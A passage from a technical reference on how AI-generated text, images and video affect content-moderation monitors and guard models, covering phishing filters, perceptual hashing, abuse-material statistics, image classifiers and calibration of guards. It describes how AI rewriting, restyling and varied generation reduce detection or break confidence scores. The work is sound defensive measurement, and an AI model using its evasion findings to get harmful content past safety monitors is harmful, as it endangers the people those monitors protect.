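| T5-Phishing | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.33 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

SecureNet did best on emails from Llama and Ministral, the two models on which T5-Phishing did worst. Which of the two detectors performs better depends on the model that wrote the emails, and the ranking reverses between GPT-5.4 and Llama. PhishingV3 was stable across five of the six models but almost stopped working on emails from DeepSeek, a failure that a test with only a few generators could miss.

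Detection rates alone would again be misleading. On DeepSeek's emails, SecureNet caught 7.4% and another filter, XGBoost, caught 87.8%. Yet both had an overall score of only 0.20, which suggests that XGBoost also flagged a lot of harmless mail.

PiMRef, one of the ten filters, scored between −0.02 and 0.16 across the six generators, far below the 99% in its makers' own test. This is most likely because it needs a realistic sender address to check, which a benchmark made up mainly of message text may not supply. A test of a monitor that combines text with other signals needs to include those signals.

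#### Why the results differ

Chen and colleagues compared phishing emails that both SecureNet and PhishingV3 caught with those that only SecureNet caught. The emails that PhishingV3 missed were 23 to 41 percentage points less likely to contain urgent language, depending on the generator, and 17 to 34 points less likely to mention a login or an account. A conversational tone made no significant difference. These are correlations, so the missing phrases may not fully explain why PhishingV3 missed the emails. Models also phrase attacks differently. For example, 84% of Gemini's emails directly told the reader to visit a page or link, compared with 37% of GPT-5.4's. A filter that relies on such phrases will do well or badly depending on which model the attacker uses.

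Results also depend on the rewriting instructions. Chen and colleagues applied three rewriting methods to the same 1,600 phishing messages. A filter called ScamLLM scored 0.57 when a model mostly swapped words for synonyms and 0.01 when a model could rewrite more freely. SecureNet scored 0.74 and 0.46 respectively. Testers should therefore record the prompt as well as the model, since two teams can both report a result for "AI-rewritten phishing" when they tested very different kinds of rewriting.

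AI also changes harmless email, which makes filtering harder. In human-written mail, phishing scored higher than harmless messages on every combination of persuasion techniques that Chen and colleagues report, such as appeals to authority or friendliness. In AI-written mail, most of these differences disappeared or reversed. The models made phishing more persuasive, but for most combinations they increased the persuasiveness of harmless messages even more. A routine reminder written by a chatbot may be as warm and compelling as a scam, so persuasion becomes less useful to a filter as a warning sign.

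### Language models as monitors

Most of the systems above are trained classifiers or sets of rules. A large language model that judges an email by its meaning might be less sensitive to wording, and recent tests partly support this. Toth and colleagues had two models sort their emails into phishing, spam and valid. Qwen-2.5-72B, a 2024 open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was less accurate on the AI-written variants than on the originals, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was up to 2 points more accurate on the variants.

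Gemini was also more consistent, though less than an operator might want. It labelled all seven versions correctly for 61% of the emails, against 53% for Qwen. Many of the errors were on spam, which both models mostly labelled as valid mail. The line between spam and an unwanted newsletter is partly subjective, and an operator who cares mainly about phishing can ignore many of these errors.

Qwen and Gemini made opposite kinds of mistakes. Qwen mistook 1,190 phishing emails for valid ones and flagged 29 valid emails as phishing, while Gemini mistook 33 phishing emails for valid ones and flagged 398 valid emails. When the researchers added the sender, links and attachment names, Gemini's errors fell to 13 and 215. Its overall accuracy barely changed, from 73.3% to 73.1%, because it also mistook more spam for valid mail. The extra information made the phishing test a little easier than real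 life, since the researchers had required every phishing variant to use a deceptive address.

*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested how often four models call true news fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote 50 true celebrity stories in the style of serious news, and the models judged both versions. GPT-5.2 wrongly called 22% of the originals and 32% of the rewrites fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 misjudged 10% of each version, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few errors on either.

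The rise for GPT-5.2 is weak evidence that AI rewriting causes false alarms. Seven articles changed from "real" to "fake" and two changed the other way, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. The rewriting changed the articles' genre as well as their author. Language models also don't always give the same answer to the same input. When Lai reran 249 true stories that DeepSeek had called fake, with the same prompt and the settings that should give the most repeatable answers, DeepSeek called 94 of them real. A tester who had rewritten those stories between the two runs might have credited the rewriting with the improvement, so the originals need a second run.

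Someone who only prompts a model can't use Su and colleagues' remedy of adding training examples, but changing the prompt sometimes helps. When Lai told DeepSeek to act as a fact-checker for entertainment news, it corrected 77 of the 155 false alarms that remained after the rerun, with no measurable loss in catching fakes. In a small trial with the same prompt, GPT-5.2 corrected 3 of 33 false alarms but raised 7 new ones.

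### When AI authorship helps or hurts detection

Detection rates tend to rise when AI-written harm is explicit, as in HateBench, or when the monitor has learned to associate AI style with harm, as in Su and colleagues' experiment. They tend to fall when a model removes the phrases the monitor relies on, or when the text comes from a generator whose style the monitor handles badly. Language models that judge the whole message may be less sensitive to rewording, but Toth and colleagues' results cover only two such models, and one of them got worse with rewording.

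A higher detection rate is an improvement only if the false positive rate hasn't risen with it. When both rise, the monitor is mostly giving higher scores to AI-written text in general, whether harmful or harmless, as Perspective did with GPT-4's text. The effect is much like lowering the threshold for everyone who uses that model. When the detection rate falls and the false positive rate stays the same or rises, the monitor has become worse at telling harmful items from harmless ones, and moving the threshold can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

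Averages over generators hide such changes. Perspective's false positive rate over all six HateBench generators was about 22%, less than half its rate on GPT-4. Averages over topics can also hide reversals. On human-written text, Perspective's F1 was higher for posts about gay people (0.80) than for posts about straight people (0.76), but on AI-written text it was lower (0.67 versus 0.83). Lai also found that error rates differed by topic among true articles before any rewriting. GPT-5.2 labeled 21% of the entertainment stories and 12% of the hard news as fake, while Claude and Gemini showed no such gap.

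Measuring each group separately takes many labelled items. A test with harmful and harmless items, five policy areas, and four sources (people and three generators) has 40 groups. With 200 items in each, a detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, and the whole test takes 2,000 human-written originals and 6,000 rewrites, all with checked labels. An operator who can't collect and label that many items should test fewer policy areas at a time but keep the harmless items and all three generators.

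## Screening generated images, video and documents

Monitors for pictures rely heavily on matching, because people who share a banned picture often pass on a file that somebody has already reviewed. Nobody has reviewed a picture that a model has just generated, so there is no reviewed copy to match it against.

### How a perceptual hash works

*MONET* (2026), a paper on a large image collection, sets out the steps for computing pHash, a common perceptual hash (the kind of fingerprint that survives resizing and small edits):

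1. Turn the picture grey and shrink it to 32 × 32 pixels.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which separates the picture into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark.
3. Keep the strengths of the 64 coarsest patterns.
4. Write 1 for each strength above the median and 0 for the others.

The result is 64 bits that describe the rough layout. Saving the picture at lower quality changes fine detail, which the hash ignores. Two pictures match if enough bits agree, a rule that *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) writes as

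M(H, H′) ≥ τ

where M counts the matching bits and τ is the threshold.

A lower τ produces more false matches, and so does a longer list. If the hash bits of unrelated pictures agreed only by chance, two such pictures would differ in 10 or fewer of their 64 bits about once in 100 million comparisons. Against a list of 2.8 million hashes, about one harmless picture in 36 would then match something. Real pictures are less random than this assumes. *MONET* reports unrelated pictures that differed by a single bit, including a shoe and a memory card, each centred on a white background.

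Operators therefore have to set strict matching thresholds, which miss many altered copies. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) reports a test in which the threshold allowed one false match per ten million comparisons. PDQ, a 256-bit hash from Meta, found 49.5% of the altered copies, and pHash found 37.3%. Checking mirrored and rotated versions as well raised PDQ's figure to 54.6%. The test included deliberate attacks, so ordinary reposts are probably easier to find.

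Hash matching can't detect a newly generated picture at any threshold, because the list of known hashes has no earlier copy to match. Asking a generator for the same scene again usually gives a different layout and therefore a different hash. Matching works once a reviewer has confirmed the picture and added its hash to the list, but only for copies of that picture.

### Child sexual abuse material

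The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives reports of suspected abuse material from online companies. According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, companies sent 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 13.9 million were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 7.3 million were unique. After staff have labelled a file, software recognises later copies, so staff view fewer duplicates and can concentrate on newer material. NCMEC also shares a list of more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, and its analysts review each file at least three times before adding its hash to the list.

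New material takes up far more staff time than copies do. If 100,000 newly generated images arrive on top of a million ordinary ones, the total number of files rises by 10%, but the number of unique files rises by about 21%, assuming the 2025 proportions of unique files and copies. For the same numbers of videos, unique files rise by about 36%.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to remove it, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic abuse material in 2025, according to its *Harm without limits* (2026). The growth rate depends heavily on what is counted. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a 14% rise in images and videos combined. Reports containing such files rose 154%, from 193 to 491, according to IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar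 by 154%* (2026). AI-generated videos rose from 13 to 3,443. If the counts for the two years are comparable, still images fell from about 7,000 to 4,586, and all the growth was in video.

Generated files are still a small part of the total. The 3,443 generated videos equal about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos in IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*. The 491 reports compare with 312,030 confirmed reports of all kinds, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). IWF probably undercounts generated files, because its analysts record a file as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this.

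More recent figures cover only children's own reports. In the first half of 2026, young people in Britain made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These include images altered without AI, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

NCMEC's figures need similar care. Its 2025 report counts 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI. Amazon sent more than 1.1 million of them after detecting possible abuse material in AI training data, and those reports contained nothing that could identify an offender or victim. A later NCMEC page, *Generative AI (GAI)*, puts the year's total at just over 400,000. About half of those don't contain enough information to show how anyone used AI. Only about 7,000 concern users who generated or possessed AI-made material, while 145,000 concern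 users who put an existing abuse file into an AI tool without a text prompt.

Matching may still help with that last group, because the file a user uploads may already be on a list even if the tool's output is new. IWF offers AI developers its list of more than 2.8 million image hashes for checking uploads and for keeping known material out of training data, according to IWF's *Generative AI Model Providers*.

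British law prohibits child sexual abuse material whether or not an AI made it, and the decision to remove a file is the same either way. But investigators need to know whether there is a child to rescue. IWF warns that a real case could be mistaken for a synthetic one, so that nobody looks for the child, or that investigators could spend scarce time on a synthetic case. Companies give investigators little help with this. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies had marked just over 11,000, even though the reporting form has had an option for it since October 2023.

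### Image safety classifiers

A picture that matches nothing on file goes to a classifier. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested eight classifiers on real and generated pictures. They used 158 keywords covering 11 kinds of unsafe content to search two public collections. The real pictures came from LAION-5B, which was drawn from the web, and the generated ones from Lexica, a gallery of pictures made with models such as Stable Diffusion. Two of the researchers labelled each picture and a third settled disagreements. After removing unclear pictures, they had 5,060 real ones, 36% unsafe, and 5,086 generated ones, 44% unsafe. The final set contains no child abuse material, so the results are only indirect evidence about classifiers that detect it.

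Seven of the eight classifiers cover sexual content. The table shows their F1 scores for it.

| Classifier | Real pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| SD_Filter | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |

Training data explains part of the pattern. NSFW_Detector and NudeNet, which were trained on real pictures, did worse on generated ones, while MultiHeaded, which was trained only on generated pictures, did better on them. The last three are general models that read both pictures and text. Some of them did better on generated pictures and others did worse.

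Qu and colleagues then found that the classifiers often missed generated pictures that had an artistic style or were arranged by the generator in a grid of four or nine. To test whether these features caused the misses, they took real pictures that the classifiers had judged correctly, gave them an oil-painting style of increasing strength, and separately cut them into grids. Accuracy generally fell as the changes became stronger. Only 17 originals remained after checks that the restyled versions still showed the same content, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Real images can also have these features, so a photograph of a painting might cause the same error. Pictures from a newer generator that makes convincing photographs might avoid it.

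GPT-4V's overall F1 score was almost the same for real pictures (0.712) and generated ones (0.707), but its scores in some categories differed widely. On political content it rose from 0.605 for real pictures to 0.909 for generated ones, and on hateful content it fell from 0.556 to 0.254. The fall may be due entirely to a smaller share of hateful pictures among the generated ones. Across both sources, GPT-4V caught 85.6% of hateful pictures and wrongly flagged 42.5% of the harmless ones in that category. At those rates, F1 would be about 0.56 if 26% of the pictures were hateful and about 0.25 if 8% were. Separate detection and false positive rates for real and generated pictures would show whether GPT-4V handles the two differently.

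As with fake news, adding the missing kind of example to the training data helped. Qu and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA on both real and generated pictures, and it outperformed the other classifiers on five external datasets.

#### Newer tests

More recent studies use better generators but make it harder to compare real and generated pictures. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that its own guard model correctly labelled 91.3% of a test set built for the study, which had 650 real and 2,213 generated pictures. Because more than three-quarters of the pictures were generated, the model could have done poorly on the real ones and still reached that score. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares three classifiers with human labels on 400 generated pictures. OpenAI's Moderation API agreed with the labels on 89.2% of the pictures, and Stable Diffusion's own safety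 checker on 59.0%.

A monitor can show high agreement of this kind and still miss a lot of harmful content. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested three moderation systems, from OpenAI, Amazon (Rekognition) and Google (ShieldGemma), on 1,500 pictures from five open models that people had labeled. Each cell gives the detection rate followed by the precision.

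| Category | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 30% / 98% | 71% / 65% | 20% / 10% |
| Violence | 69% / 93% | 63% / 94% | 37% / 59% |
| Self-harm | 15% / 93% | 65% / 18% | 59% / 9% |
| Hate speech | 4% / 4% | 7% / 100% | 56% / 22% |
| Stereotypes | 8% / 5% | 0% / 0% | 32% / 10% |

OpenAI's 15% for self-harm is low mostly because the researchers set the threshold at 0.5. A randomly chosen self-harm picture scored higher than a randomly chosen picture without self-harm 95% of the time, so a lower threshold would catch many more. For stereotypes the same measure was 47%, slightly worse than chance, and no threshold can fix that. OpenAI and ShieldGemma have no category for stereotypes or hate speech in pictures, so the researchers used the highest score from any category. People also disagreed about what counts as a stereotype.

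Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that the systems struggle partly because they learned from real photographs, but their test can't show this because it includes no real photographs for comparison. In the same test, SPAI, a detector of generated images, gave an average score of 87.6% to safe generated pictures and 79.9% to the most extreme ones. A version also trained on pictures from social media gave the safe pictures 81.4% and the most extreme ones 97.3%. A detection rate measured on harmless pictures may therefore be wrong for harmful ones, which is a problem for anyone who wants to measure the AI-generated share of harmful pictures.

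Video adds harms that older categories don't cover. For *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (2026), Mi, Zhang and colleagues collected 605 AI-generated videos from TikTok, RedNote and YouTube, and experts in child education labelled the risks to young viewers. The most common risks included distorted bodies, mistaken ideas about anatomy, and dangerous acts that a child might copy. A classifier for nudity or violence would pass most such videos. Mi and colleagues' system samples 64 evenly spaced frames, or about one every nine seconds in a ten-minute video, so it could miss something brief. They found the videos through AI labels and tags, so the collection can't show how common these risks are in unlabelled AI video or in ordinary children's video.

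### Networks of channels that upload varied video

Spammers on video platforms often run many channels at once. When the channels upload copies of one video, software can group the copies and reviewers can deal with the whole group. A generator lets the spammer give each channel its own version, with a different voice, language or set of scenes. Mathur, Zhao and colleagues, in *The Synthetic Gap*, explain that such videos are too different to fall into the same duplicate cluster, although the channels still behave alike. Their system at Google, SAFE (Scaled Abuse Forensics Examiner), investigates groups of channels that other tools have marked as suspicious. It divides the work among several agents, which are language models with separate tasks:

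- The channel cluster agent examines known links between the channels and looks for shared infrastructure.
- The behaviour agent examines devices, network providers and upload times. It might find, for example, that every channel runs the same version of an operating system and uploads within the same five seconds.
- The content agent looks for policy violations, repeated scripts and visual flaws that recur across channels. One part is a model trained on known violations, and another uses a few examples to judge whether new material breaks the spirit of a policy.
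- The root agent assigns the tasks, checks the answers and decides whether the channels are a coordinated operation.

The design makes sense, because changing the video doesn't change who uploaded it or when. Published evidence that it works is thin. Mathur and colleagues write that early deployment reduced investigation time, but they give no figures for the reduction, for accuracy, or for how many innocent groups the system flagged. The measures they intend to use include agreement with human analysts, which would show that SAFE can reproduce the analysts' judgments, but not that those judgments are right. They also plan to count the abusive trends that earlier tools had missed, which would be more informative if somebody also checked a sample of the groups that SAFE cleared.

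Google has published results for a related system that removes groups of spam channels. In Mathur, Liu and colleagues' *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, the part that judges content had a precision of 95% for both spam stories with synthetic voices and sexual spam. Its detection rate was 83% for the stories and 68% for the sexual spam. The system can also approve channels without human review, and its weakest result was for approvals in the category for shocking videos that endanger children, where only 72% were correct. These results are from training, and performance in live use may differ.

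The published summaries of this work also differ. Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) describe a deployed system that closed 130,000 channels in 50,000 groups over six months and saved about 83 hours of review. Liu, Tan and Liu (2026), under the same title, describe an evaluation on 16,250 channels a week, with more than 1,100 hours saved each week and no closures. SAFE does a different job, so neither set of figures can replace its missing results.

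### Receipts, damage photographs and identity documents

In fraud screening, an image is only evidence for a claim, for example that an employee paid for a meal, a car has a dent, or a customer is who they say they are. As with text, AI use doesn't determine whether the claim is honest. A driver may use an AI editing tool to brighten a photograph of real damage, and a genuine receipt can support a dishonest claim.

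Matching helps insurers when a fraudster reuses a photograph from the web or an earlier claim. It can help a little when the fraudster takes a second photograph of the same object, but ordinary hashes are poor at this. In the October 2026 benchmark that tested PDQ, a learned fingerprint called SSCD linked very similar photographs of the same product in 139 of 216 cases, compared with 31 for PDQ and 3 for pHash. Matching doesn't help with a newly generated dent, because no earlier photograph of it exists.

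Documents are even harder to screen. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, describes two ways perceptual hashing misses duplicates. Noise and distortion can give two scans of the same page different hashes, and two forms with the same template can get different hashes because people filled them in differently. The audit instead used software that finds small distinctive points in each image and counts how many match between images. A fraud team could use this to find receipts that share a layout, but genuine receipts from one shop also share a layout, so the team would still need another reason to suspect them.

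The better checks compare the picture with records the sender doesn't control. For a receipt, these include the time and amount of the card payment and the shop's sales record. For a damage claim, they include earlier photographs of the car, the date the policy began, the repairer's invoice and the other driver's account. An in-person inspection costs more but doesn't depend on a submitted picture.

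Identity documents have some built-in checks. The printed code lines in a passport contain check digits, calculated by multiplying the characters' values by 7, 3 and 1 in turn, adding the results and keeping the last digit. A generator that invents plausible numbers will usually get these digits wrong, but a careful forger can calculate them because the formula is public. The data on a passport's chip is much stronger evidence, because the issuing country has signed it cryptographically. A service that accepts only a photograph of the passport cannot check that signature, so it has to rely more on the issuing authority's records, if it has access to them, and on whether the same phone has opened other accounts.

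Some invented figures show how much a record can add. Suppose that 1% of expense claims contain a forged receipt, and that an image detector flags 80% of the forgeries and 1% of the genuine receipts. These are the same rates as in the earlier example of 100,000 posts, so again about 45% of the flags are correct. Suppose also that the card records show no matching payment for 90% of forged receipts and 5% of genuine ones, since some people pay in cash. If the two checks make unrelated errors, the odds that a flagged receipt with no payment is forged are

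(0.01 / 0.99) × (0.80 / 0.01) × (0.90 / 0.05) ≈ 14.5

or about 94%. If a matching payment does turn up, the last factor becomes 0.10 / 0.95 and the probability falls to about 8%.

A new image generator might cut the detector's success rate from 80% to 40% overnight, but a fake receipt would still have no matching card payment. The payment check can miss an employee who buys something, claims for it and then returns it, or who submits a real receipt for a private dinner. A fraud model therefore also needs data on refunds and the employee's past claims. For cash purchases, it may have little to use except the image of the receipt.

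## Resetting confidence scores and thresholds

A team that sets a threshold at 0.9 relies on what a score of 0.9 meant in its test data. AI-written input can change that meaning, and the old threshold then produces more false alarms, more misses or both, even though the monitor hasn't changed. To reset the threshold, the team has to find out what the scores mean now and decide again how to balance false alarms against misses.

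### Measuring how far off the scores are

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), a tester sorts a monitor's decisions into bands by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving larger bands more weight:

ECE = Σ (share of decisions in the band) × |accuracy in the band − average confidence in the band|

Confidence here means confidence in the decision, so allowing a post that scores 0.1 for harm is a decision with a confidence of 0.9.

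Suppose a monitor makes 100 decisions. For 60 of them, its average confidence is 95%, but only 48 (80%) are right. For the other 40, its average confidence is 65%, and 26 (65%) are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9%.

When harm is rare, a monitor can have a low ECE even if its scores are useless. The monitor in the first table of this reference flagged 1,790 of 100,000 posts, and 45% of its flags were right. Suppose its average confidence was 95% for the flags and 99.8% for the posts it allowed, which is about how often it was right to allow them. It is then overconfident by 50 percentage points on its flags, but they make up less than 2% of its decisions, so the ECE is only 0.9%. An operator should calculate the calibration error separately for flagged posts and for scores near the threshold.

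A low ECE also doesn't guarantee a good monitor. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested language models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public benchmarks. Of the five general-purpose models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 12.7%, but it missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless ones. Its overall ECE of 36.8% hides the difference between its ECE on harmful items, 3%, and on harmless ones, 73%.

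### Guard models in 2024 and 2026

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found all of them poorly calibrated. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, 11.4%. The guards tended to be overconfident, and several made most of their decisions with over 90% confidence.

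Calibration also depended on which model had written the response. On replies to jailbreak prompts, Llama-Guard's ECE was 10.5% when Llama 2 had written the reply and 49.4% when Solar had. Llama-Guard's developers had trained it on replies from Llama models, and Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on replies from more varied models handle this variation better. The ECE of WildGuard, one of those guards, still ranged from 9.2% to 37.3%. Some of the variation may come from differences in how often models comply with jailbreak prompts rather than from writing style, because a guard that confidently misses harm will have a higher ECE on replies from a model that often complies.

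These guards and response models are now old, but newer guards have similar problems. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guards on seven datasets. The table shows the ECE of six of these guards.

| Guard | Average | Best dataset | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 1.9% | 16.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 2.5% | 26.6% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 2.1% | 23.8% |
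| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 3.4% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3.2% | 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 3.3% | 65.4% |

Llama Guard 4 is newer and larger than Llama Guard 3 but has a higher average ECE. Most guards read a text and then predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard, the researchers' own model, instead estimates how likely the text would be under each label and compares the two. On average, it does only slightly better than Llama Guard 3, but its worst result is much better.

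ECE figures from different tests aren't comparable. On the ToxicChat dataset, Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 14.5% in Liu and colleagues' test and 7.7% in Lek and colleagues', so the two teams must have run the guard or calculated the error differently. Their results show that a guard's confidence can become unreliable on unfamiliar data. But neither team compared human-written prompts with AI-written versions of the same prompts, so we can't tell from these results how much of the problem AI authorship causes.

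### Correcting the scores

The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides a language model's raw weights for "yes" and "no" by a number T before turning them into a score:

score = exp(yes / T) / (exp(yes / T) + exp(no / T))

A temperature (T) above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. If the logit for "yes" is 4 higher than the logit for "no", the score is 0.98 with T = 1 and 0.88 with T = 2. Engineers choose the T whose scores best fit a set of labelled examples.

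Temperature scaling keeps posts in the same order and leaves every decision at a threshold of 0.5 unchanged. Decisions at any other threshold change unless the team also converts the threshold. With T = 2, an old score of 0.90 becomes 0.75. A team that rescales its scores but leaves the threshold at 0.9 has in effect raised the old threshold to 0.988, and the monitor will miss more of the posts it should flag.

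In Hu's test, temperature scaling cut the ECE of six general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The best values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so all six had been very overconfident. Hu fitted T on half of the items and tested it on the other half, which came from the same seven benchmarks. Liu and colleagues fitted T on one small dataset and applied it to the others, as an operator without labels for new traffic would have to. Llama-Guard's average ECE on responses fell only from 22.7% to 19.4%, and MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. The labelled examples used to fit T therefore need to resemble current traffic, including its AI-written part.

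Contextual calibration needs no labels. The operator gives the guard a blank message, which should favour neither answer, and treats any preference as bias. The method then divides each probability for a real message by the matching probability for the blank one, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a guard gives a blank message a 75% chance of being safe and a real message a 60% chance. Dividing gives 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8 for "safe" and 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6 for "unsafe". The corrected probability of "unsafe" is 1.6 / 2.4, or 67%, so the decision changes from "safe" to "unsafe".

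Contextual calibration modestly improved most guards on prompts, but WildGuard's average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% chance of being safe, which may explain the increase. Correcting for that baseline turns a 1% chance of harm into 67%. On responses, the method made seven of the nine guards worse, and MD-Judge's ECE nearly tripled.

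Developers can also retrain the guard. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training Llama Guard models to be robust to rewording cut their ECE by 35–40% on one benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter version still had an ECE of about 23%.

#### When nobody may read the messages

Some companies promise customers that no employee will read their messages, so they can't label new traffic. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tried having a second model predict whether a guard's decision was right. For each of 13 datasets, GPT-5.4 received ten labelled examples from the other datasets and then judged the guard's decisions on that one. The guard, Granite Guardian, was right 58% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether it was right 84% of the time.

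Since the guard has only two possible answers, predicting whether it is right amounts to predicting whether the message is harmful. GPT-5.4 was therefore acting as a better monitor, and much of the gain may come from using a stronger model. Its predictions were also too weak to certify the guards' decisions. At the best settings for three guards, an operator could keep between 37.5% and 52% of the decisions, and 15% of those would still be wrong.

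#### Guards that reason before they answer

Some newer guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which can leave an operator with no useful threshold to adjust. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found that 99.8% of one such guard's scores were at 0 or 1. If thousands of messages share a score of 1, neither temperature scaling nor a new threshold can separate the doubtful ones from the clear ones. Na's own guard, which answers without reasoning, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%.

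In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to classify unsafe text. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the model caught 40.0% of unsafe text when it answered directly and 13.8% when it reasoned first. Reasoning improved overall accuracy but raised the model's confidence scores on its mistakes. In one example, the estimated probability that a safe message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. Combining the scores from both modes kept the strengths of each.

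These were small models, and the large reasoning models of late 2026 may behave differently. Some providers also hide the raw weights, so an operator can only ask the model to state its confidence. In Hu's test, stated confidence had a lower ECE than the raw scores for all six models, but it was worse at identifying which decisions were wrong. Chegini and colleagues found that on several datasets, a threshold on stated confidence caught nothing at a false positive rate of 1%.

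### What rewriting the style does to confidence

In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) tested how a model's confidence changes when an article's style changes but its facts stay the same. They asked three small models (LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether articles from three news datasets were real or fake, then repeated the test on rewritten versions.

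The rewritten articles came from an earlier study, *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2023), which used a language model to rewrite fake articles in the style of a mainstream outlet such as CNN, and real articles in the style of a tabloid such as the National Enquirer. The F1 scores of 13 detectors fell by 3 to 38 points. The largest drop was for a general-purpose model not trained for the task. On celebrity news, detectors trained for the task lost at most 6 points.

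In Singh and colleagues' test, accuracy on the rewritten articles fell to between 56% and 69% of its original value, but the models stayed about as confident as before, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 23 to 35 points. On one dataset, LLaMA-3-8B classified 87% of the original articles correctly, with an ECE of 1.6%. Under the strongest attack it classified 37% correctly, which is worse than guessing. An operator who sent only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer would have sent few of these mistakes.

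In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues compared the effects of rewriting articles in different tones. An objective or neutral tone changed ECE by between −3 and +10 points. A sensational or emotional tone raised it by 22 to 40 points and cut accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original value.

The attack results also suggest that false alarms on true stories caused much of the drop in accuracy. Four sets of rewritten articles covered every pairing of two mainstream styles for the fake articles with two tabloid styles for the real ones. On the same dataset, LLaMA-3-8B was right about 37% of the time when the real articles imitated the National Enquirer and about 59% when they imitated The Sun. The fake articles imitated the same two outlets in both cases, so the difference must come from the real ones. If half of the articles were real, accuracy on the real articles differed by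 about 44 points.

This makes the main figures less alarming to an operator as evidence about evasion, since few honest publishers ask a chatbot to make true stories sound like a tabloid. A person who asks a chatbot to tidy up a post probably gets something closer to the neutral rewrites, but the averages could hide problems with those too. If neutral wording makes both true and false stories look more believable, false alarms fall and misses rise, and overall accuracy may barely change. Singh and colleagues don't report the two kinds of error separately.

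The study has other limitations. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, wrote all the rewrites in the tone experiment, and its sensational articles may have been unusually alike. The study also has no control task, such as naming each article's topic, to test whether the sensational articles made the models worse at judging truth in particular or whether the models do worse on unfamiliar text in general. One of the three datasets has only 90 test articles.

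### How alarms and misses change

This example uses invented figures to show how two changes in a monitor's input affect one threshold. The monitor reads a million messages, 1% of them harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

People then start using chatbots, and eventually AI writes half of the harmful messages and half of the harmless ones. On the AI-written messages, the monitor's detection rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 3%. Later, attackers send another 20,000 harmful AI-written messages.

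| | At the start | Half AI-written | 20,000 more harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Caught | 9,000 | 8,500 | 24,500 |
| Missed | 1,000 | 1,500 | 5,500 |
| False alarms | 9,900 | 19,800 | 19,800 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 85% | 82% |
| Precision | 48% | 30% | 55% |

By the end, users receive more than five times as many harmful messages as at the start, and the monitor wrongly flags twice as many harmless ones. But precision is also higher, so reviewers who see only flagged messages would not notice that the monitor has become worse.

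Checking allowed messages would reveal the problem. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about 2 harmful messages at the start and about 11 at the end, too few for a precise estimate but enough to justify a closer look.

### Adjusting for a new base rate

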